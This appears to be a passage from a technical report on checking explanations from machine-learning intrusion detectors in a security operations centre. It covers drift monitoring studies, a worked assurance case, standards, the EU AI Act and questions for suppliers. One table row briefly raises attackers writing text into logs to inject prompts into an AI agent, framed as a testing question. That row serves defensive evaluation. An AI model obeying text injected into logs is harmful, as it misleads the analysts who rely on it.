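Old alerts can't reveal a new kind of attack, so the SOC also has to watch live ones. Nugraha and Bauschert (2026), in *E2D2*, monitored an intrusion detector's attributions on five network datasets with simulated changes. For each window of 500 traffic records, E2D2 measures how far each feature's typical attribution has moved from a reference period and combines the movements into one score. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds

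θ = median + κ × MAD

Both figures come from scores in the reference period. MAD is the median absolute deviation, or the typical distance from the median, and κ is 2. If the scores were normally distributed and both figures were exact, about 9% of unchanged windows would exceed θ. In the experiments, the best version raised 45.3 false alarms per 100 unchanged windows.

The reference period probably caused the high false-alarm rate. It had only five windows, and E2D2 measured change against explanations from those same five, so they looked closer to the reference than later windows did. Raising the threshold by a quarter and requiring three alarms in a row reduced the rate only to 29.6. A SOC would do better to set the threshold using dozens of quiet periods kept out of the reference. Under the same assumption of a normal distribution, a κ of 3.45 would give one false alarm per 100 windows.

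Monitoring the traffic worked slightly better than monitoring explanations. A method that used only the input features had an F1 score of 0.868 and 25.1 false alarms per 100 windows. E2D2, which monitors explanations, scored 0.848 even after the researchers had picked the best of 48 configurations and tuned its alarms. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that monitoring explanations worked better in its experiments, so a team should try both.

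E2D2 names the one or two features behind each alarm. The published overlaps imply that nearly nine in ten of the named features had changed when the researchers simulated a gradual infrastructure upgrade, but only about four in ten when they simulated a change in attackers' behaviour. Picking features at random would get one in four right.

*FMMO* (2026) combines several monitors and calls for an audit when any one of them raises an alarm. This catches more kinds of change but also produces more false alarms. Three independent monitors that each raise a false alarm in 5% of periods would trigger an unnecessary audit in about 14% of periods.

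Experts should also review a random sample of live alerts each week, including closed ones, again without seeing the model's verdict. This is the only part of the procedure that measures current errors directly. But if one closed alert in 1,000 belongs to a new attack, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of containing such an alert, so it makes sense to spend part of the review on alerts that look unfamiliar.

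### CADE and unfamiliar samples

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, built an early system for finding and explaining such samples. CADE trains a separate neural network to reduce each sample to a few numbers, so that samples of the same class lie close together and different classes lie far apart. It then measures a new sample's distance d from the centre of each known class:

A = |d − median distance in the class| / MAD

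CADE measures how far a sample's distance from each class's centre differs from the median distance for that class, divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD). It flags the sample if this score exceeds 3.5 for every class. If members of a malware family typically lie 1.0 from its centre, with a MAD of 0.2, a sample at 1.9 scores 4.5, so CADE treats it as outside that family.

The researchers left one malware family or attack type at a time out of the training data and checked whether CADE flagged it as new. CADE's average F1 score was 0.96 on both Android malware and network traffic, compared with at most 0.80 for two other methods. They also tested CADE on 20,613 Windows malware files from a security company. After training on 10 families, it detected 153 of 160 new families, with an F1 score of 0.95. When it was trained on 15 families, the score fell to 0.87. Many of the false alarms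 were new variants of known families, which an analyst might want to see anyway.

CADE also helped choose samples for labelling. Retraining an Android detector with just 150 samples that CADE had selected raised its F1 score on a newer dataset from 0.70 to 0.92.

To explain a flagged sample, CADE looks for a small set of features that set it apart from the nearest known class. Changing those features to values typical of that class should bring the sample close to it. On one Android family, this reduced the distance by 98.8% and made 97.6% of samples look familiar. On one type of network attack, it reduced the distance by 80%, but only 1.4% of samples looked familiar, so the explanations covered only part of what was unusual. Each Android explanation had about 45 features, which is too many for triage. CADE's explanations also describe its own network, so they can't show why the SOC's detector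 gave its verdict.

CADE performed much worse on a dataset covering a longer period. When Haque and colleagues applied it to their dataset of apps spanning 12 years, its F1 score was 0.44, compared with 0.89 on the API Graph dataset.

### Checking explanations against known attacker behaviour

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, November 2026) describes a system that would show investigators several of these checks. For each Windows file, it would display a calibrated probability, the main attributions, a flag if the file is unfamiliar, and a semantic consistency score. The study has no results yet.

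The consistency score translates the top features into attack techniques, using two public catalogues of malicious behaviour, MITRE ATT&CK and the Malware Behavior Catalog. It compares this set, M, with the techniques R that a separate analysis tool found in the file:

C = 2|M ∩ R| / (|M| + |R|)

If the features point to three techniques, the tool lists four, and two appear in both sets, C is 4/7, or 0.57. Alharbi and Syed plan to compare the scores with those from a shuffled translation table, to see how much agreement arises by chance.

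The researchers will train on 2.34 million files from 52 weeks and test on 540,000 from the following 12 weeks. They will compare each week's 45,000 files with a fixed reference period from before the test, using alarm thresholds chosen in advance. They will measure whether low consistency scores identify wrong verdicts, and whether the alarms come before a check of measured performance would raise one. Twelve weeks may be too short to tell, because the dataset's creators suggest its features resist small changes over time.

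Even with good results, the score would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and a faithful explanation would score badly if the analysis tool had missed the technique it pointed to. Files whose top features have no known link to behaviour get no score. If new malware falls into that group, the average score could stay high while covering fewer files, so a team would need to track both the average and the share of files scored.

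### Whether a change in explanations is a warning

A model's explanations can change without the model losing accuracy. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that adds two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. If the ranges swap, the predictions are as accurate as before and have the same distribution, but each feature's contributions have changed.

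Accuracy can also fall while explanations stay the same. Suppose attackers take over a file-sharing service that the accounts department has used for years. The traffic, score and explanation don't change, but the activity is now theft. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this kind of change, known as concept shift, or predict a loss of accuracy. Doing either would require labels for the new data.

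In some conditions, explanations change before a model's reliability falls below its target. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, trained models to classify simulated networks by either of two patterns, then gradually removed one pattern and later the other. They recorded when the explanations changed and when the models stopped meeting a 90% reliability target. For four kinds of gradual change, the explanations gave a median warning of 8 to 14.5 time steps, though one of the four needed a second signal that the researchers added after the first failed. The explanations gave no warning when both patterns disappeared at once.

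The warning depends on the model being able to fall back on the second pattern. While that pattern remains, the model can shift to it and stay accurate, and the explanation shows the shift. Eighteen of the 30 models could classify well from the second pattern alone, and their median warnings were 14 to 29 steps for three kinds of gradual change. For the other 12 models, the alarm typically came 3.5 steps too late.

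The main signal also missed some harmful changes. When the researchers increased the number of background connections, all 30 models fell below the reliability target without triggering an alarm. On real Bitcoin transactions, the main signal gave 27 steps' warning of a gradual change the researchers introduced, but no signal warned of the disruption when a darknet market shut down.

LAMDA's results are also discouraging. The distance between one month's top features and the next month's was high whether detection was good or poor, and one of its few sharp drops came in September 2017, the year detection collapsed. A monitor based on this distance would have raised alarms almost constantly, then stopped when they were most needed.

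A SOC can check in advance whether its model can still detect attacks when their timing looks ordinary. Engineers set the timing features to ordinary values in the reference attacks and count how many the model still detects. If it detects nearly all of them, a gradual fall in timing's contribution could give the team time to retrain before attacks get through. If it misses half, detection will probably fall as soon as attackers change their timing, and the team may not notice until the weekly review of closed alerts.

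## Documenting and judging the evidence

After these tests, a SOC has stability figures, deletion results, findings from an experiment with analysts and a log of updates, often in different files with different owners. Someone still has to decide from this evidence what analysts may do with the explanations. An assurance case can support that decision with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Safety engineers have written such cases for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades. The case starts by stating the use, because the same results can justify one use and rule out another.

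### A worked assurance case

This example covers the detector that flagged the accounts workstation. Suppose the detector is a boosted-tree model explained with TreeSHAP, and the screen shows bytes and packets as one group. The results are invented, but a SOC could collect all of them with the tests described earlier. The main claim is "Analysts may use these explanations to direct an investigation but not to close an alert." This claim applies only to one version of the model and to alerts that score above 0.5.

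Four supporting claims have to hold. The team sets a pass mark for each before it runs any tests.

| Supporting claim | Pass mark | Result | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial edits and retraining rarely change what an analyst looks up first | No failures in 300 edited alerts; an average of at most 5% of 200 reference alerts over 20 retrainings | 0 of 300; 4% | The reference alerts include no attacks from the past six months |
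| The model relied on the feature at the top of the list | Deleting it lowers the score more than deleting another feature at random, in at least 85% of alerts | 141 of 150 (94%) | 8% of the test inputs broke a protocol rule |
| The explanation helps analysts find the record that settles the alert | More analysts find it within three lookups than with the verdict alone | 36 of 48 (75%), against 24 of 48 (50%) | Twelve analysts from one SOC, who knew it was a test |
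| Analysts keep to the limit on use | At most 5% of closed tickets cite only the explanation | 6 of 200 (3%) | An analyst can cite a record without weighing it |

The ban on using explanations to close alerts also needs evidence. For alerts that scored below 0.5, the top feature had more effect than a random one in only 84 of 150 cases (56%), compared with about 50% expected from a meaningless ranking. When the model wrongly judged an attack harmless, analysts who saw its explanation missed 21 of 48 attacks (44%), while those who saw only the verdict missed 10 of 48 (21%). The case should include these unfavourable results because, without them, the next manager would see no reason for the ban and might drop it.

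The fourth claim is easy to forget. Writing "not to close an alert" in a document won't stop an analyst who has two minutes to decide and a plausible explanation on the screen. The team therefore hides explanations for alerts below the threshold, and its ticket form requires a record from outside the model before anyone can close an alert.

A reviewer should check the margins of error as well as the results. Six tickets in 200 is 3%, but the true share could be as high as 6.4%, which would fail. Sampling 600 tickets would lower that upper limit to about 4.7% if the rate stayed the same. The third row shows a benefit of 25 percentage points, but the true benefit could be between about 4 and 46 points after allowing for the similarity between decisions by the same analyst.

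Uncertainty also accumulates across the claims. If the team is 95% sure of each of the four, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If they are not independent, the chance is between 80% and 95%. Adding a fifth necessary claim can lower the chance that they all hold, so making the case longer doesn't always make it stronger.

Other gaps affect the whole case. Nobody has tested whether an attacker could shape traffic to mislead the explanation, and no attribution can show that a log is missing. For each gap, a named person either accepts the risk until a set date or schedules a test.

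The SOC stops showing the explanations, and analysts return to the standard playbook, if:

- an update changes the first lookup on more than 21 of the 200 reference alerts, and engineers can't find a legitimate cause within a week
- the deletion result for flagged alerts falls below 85%
- more than 5% of a quarterly sample of closed tickets cite only the explanation
- someone changes the model, the explanation method or its background data without rerunning the first two tests
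- twelve months pass without a new experiment with analysts.

The SOC manager, rather than the engineers who built the detector, decides whether one of these conditions has occurred.

### Disclosing instability

Few analysts will read the whole case, so the detector's documentation needs a short warning about explanations that change with retraining. Caraker and colleagues offer a template. It names the correlated features, gives their estimated flip rate and tells readers to treat them as interchangeable. They also recommend reporting the group's total contribution. For the workstation alert, this might read:

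"Bytes and packets are correlated (0.9), and their ranking reverses in about 40% of retrainings. Together they contributed +0.39 to this score. The raw counts of both are worth checking before deciding what kind of traffic this is."

The last sentence is an addition to the template, because features that are interchangeable for the model may not be for an analyst.

The template also calls the ranking between groups stable if the average gap passes a statistical test (Z > 1.96). With 25 models, a pair of groups that only just passes would still swap order in about 35% of single retrainings, so a SOC that displays the attributions of one deployed model shouldn't copy that sentence.

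The list of unstable pairs in a disclosure should come from retraining the model. Caraker and colleagues advise suppliers to start with a quick screen of a single model, which compares how often its trees split on each feature. On their medical data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs. On two datasets with many features, between a third and a half of the flagged pairs were false alarms.

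A warning such as "explanations are indicative and may vary" is useless because an analyst can't tell from it which features to doubt or what to do instead.

### What standards and official guidance ask for

None of the main standards or guidance documents sets a pass mark for explanations. NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closest to defining a good explanation. Under its four principles, a system should give a reason for its output, the reader should be able to understand the reason, the reason should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only in conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. The third principle is equivalent to faithfulness. None of the four requires stability, so a system whose explanations changed with every retraining could satisfy them all.

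NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has been at version 1.0 since January 2023. One of its stated outcomes is that an organisation explains, validates and documents its model and interprets the output in context. Organisations that follow the framework have to measure this, but they choose the measurements themselves. According to algeriatech.news, NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

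NIST's profile for AI and cybersecurity is still unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Explanations in a SOC belong to the second area. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, and comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST still listed it as a draft in August 2026, when it published Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026). The next step is an initial public draft, according to Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles*. Suppliers therefore have no final version to comply with yet, and the underlying framework sets outcomes to aim for rather than tests.

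ISO/IEC TS 6254 is the international document devoted to explainability. ISO/IEC (2025) published the first edition in September as a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It describes explanation methods and gives guidance on which ones suit which objectives over a system's life. A team could use it to shortlist methods, but would still have to decide how faithful or stable an explanation needs to be.

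Cybersecurity agencies have concentrated on protecting AI systems from attack. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, covers topics such as access to model files. In December 2025, US and Australian agencies led the development of principles for using AI with industrial equipment, which call for human oversight and failsafes. Neither document includes a measurable test of explanations.

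A supplier's statement that a tool "aligns with" any of these documents is therefore not evidence that the tool's explanations are reliable. The documents are more useful for drafting an assurance case, because each principle can become a supporting claim once the SOC adds a test and a pass mark.

### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act places its main transparency and human oversight duties on high-risk systems, which probably don't include most SOC tools. A system can be high-risk because it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or because its use is listed in Annex III. That list includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. However, Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety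 components.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of systems outside the infrastructure category, such as tools that detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses. Another of the Commission's examples, close to a SOC's daily work, is software that monitors an energy grid's communication network and alerts security staff to possible intrusions, but operates independently of the systems that control the grid.

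The word "solely" matters when a tool has more than one use. If a water company uses the workstation detector to warn its analysts about stolen files, that use is cybersecurity. If the company also uses it to stop a pump when commands look abnormal, so that the pipes don't burst, the tool directly protects equipment and people and may be a safety component. The Commission's draft would also require the company to be one that its government has formally identified as critical.

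The exclusion has limits. It comes from a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but can't override its articles, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The draft guidelines also date from May 2026, before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition covers components intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. It also covers components whose failure endangers them, so the status of a security tool in a hospital could be disputed. A cybersecurity tool can still be high-risk by another route, for instance as part of some radio equipment. Annex III also lists AI for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, so a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats needs a separate legal assessment.

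Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Neither article sets a minimum for how faithful or stable explanations must be. Disclosing any instability in the explanations would be relevant evidence for Article 13, and an experiment with planted wrong verdicts would be relevant evidence for Article 14.

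Caraker and colleagues go further and argue that a supplier who uses correlated features without disclosing the instability may be breaking the law, though they acknowledge that no regulator has reviewed their interpretation. Their claim is too broad, because the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and only where the instability could create one of the listed risks.

These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A design already on the market by the relevant date doesn't have to meet the new requirements until the supplier changes it significantly. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant change.

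Measurable tests may eventually come from harmonised standards. Suppliers who follow these standards are presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development.

Organisations that supply or use AI, including SOC tools that are not high-risk, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Showing analysts which planted mistakes they accepted would be a sensible way to do this.

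### Questions for a supplier that keeps its model secret

A supplier can answer all of these questions without revealing the model's parameters.

| Question | Useful answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation come from the model that produced the score? | The method, its baseline, and whether it queries the deployed model or a copy | "We use SHAP, the industry standard" |
| How often does the first reason change when you retrain? | A rate over at least 20 retrainings, for each type of alert | "Our explanations are fully reproducible", which may only mean a fixed random seed |
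| How do you know that the explanation describes the model? | Deletion results next to those of a random ranking, with separate figures for harmless verdicts | "The contributions add up to the score", or "analysts rate them 4.7 out of 5" |
| How many real attacks did the tool close, and what reasons did it give? | The number missed, the number tested, and examples | "99% accuracy", which closing every alert would achieve if 1% were attacks |
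| What appears on the screen when a log is missing? | A demonstration with one log switched off | "The agent checks all relevant sources" |
| What happens if an attacker writes text into a log? | Results for the current model against a tester who could see the output and try again | "Our filter blocks prompt injection" |
| How will we know that you have changed the model? | Advance notice, and a period with access to both versions | "Updates are automatic and need no action" |
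| May we run our own tests and share the results? | A right to do so in the contract | A demonstration on alerts that the supplier chose |

The last question matters most, because a customer who can replay its own alerts can check several of the other answers. Even if the tool returns only a verdict, the customer can run a simple deletion test. If removing the first reason changes the verdict on 60 of 100 flagged alerts, and removing another feature at random changes it on 12, the explanations identify something the model uses.

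Unlimited queries could help someone copy a supplier's model, but that risk doesn't justify refusing a few thousand queries under contract, or a test by an outside laboratory that both sides trust. Customers also have secrets to protect. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, an operator that its government has identified as critical can require a product to meet the high-risk rules without revealing that status.

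If the supplier's answer is inadequate, the customer has no evidence for relying on the explanations and should restrict their use, even though they may not be bad. For example, the customer might have analysts treat each reason as an unverified lead and hide the reasons for any alert the tool recommends closing. If the supplier also refuses to allow tests, the customer should value the product as if it came without explanations.

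### Independent audits and the risk of paperwork

An independent audit requires someone other than the builder or seller to choose the test alerts, and neither the builder nor the seller should be able to suppress a bad result. NIST's risk framework calls for regular assessments by outside assessors or by internal experts who didn't develop the system. In a large organisation, a separate security testing team could do this. Two smaller SOCs could test each other's tools with replayed alerts, after removing sensitive data. A commercial laboratory has more time and equipment, but if the supplier pays for the audit and can choose another laboratory next year, the customer should ask to see every result.

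Independent testing can change the findings. LEMNA, for example, performed worse in Warnecke and colleagues' tests than in its inventors' own. When an insider runs the test, publishing detailed results helps. Outsiders can use Bono's figures from the Microsoft trial, for instance, to check the argument for closing emails unread.

EU law doesn't usually provide for assessment by outside bodies. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, it currently does so only for biometric systems. The supplier of a high-risk system for a water network would assess its own compliance, although public authorities could inspect it later.

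A more basic objection is that assurance cases encourage people to write documents instead of testing. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. A SOC could easily make the same assumption about a detector that has run for years without a known missed attack.

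The objection is a good reason to keep the case short and easy to challenge. Setting pass marks before the tests prevents a team from fitting them to the results. One person should be assigned to argue that the main claim is false, with enough time to pick a result at random and reproduce it from the saved data. The team should also record which decisions the case has changed. If it has never led anyone to restrict a use, delay a release or repeat a test, it probably serves no purpose beyond documentation.

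A small SOC may not have time to test and document thoroughly. It should first test with some deliberately wrong verdicts, then record the claim, results, gaps and withdrawal conditions on one page.
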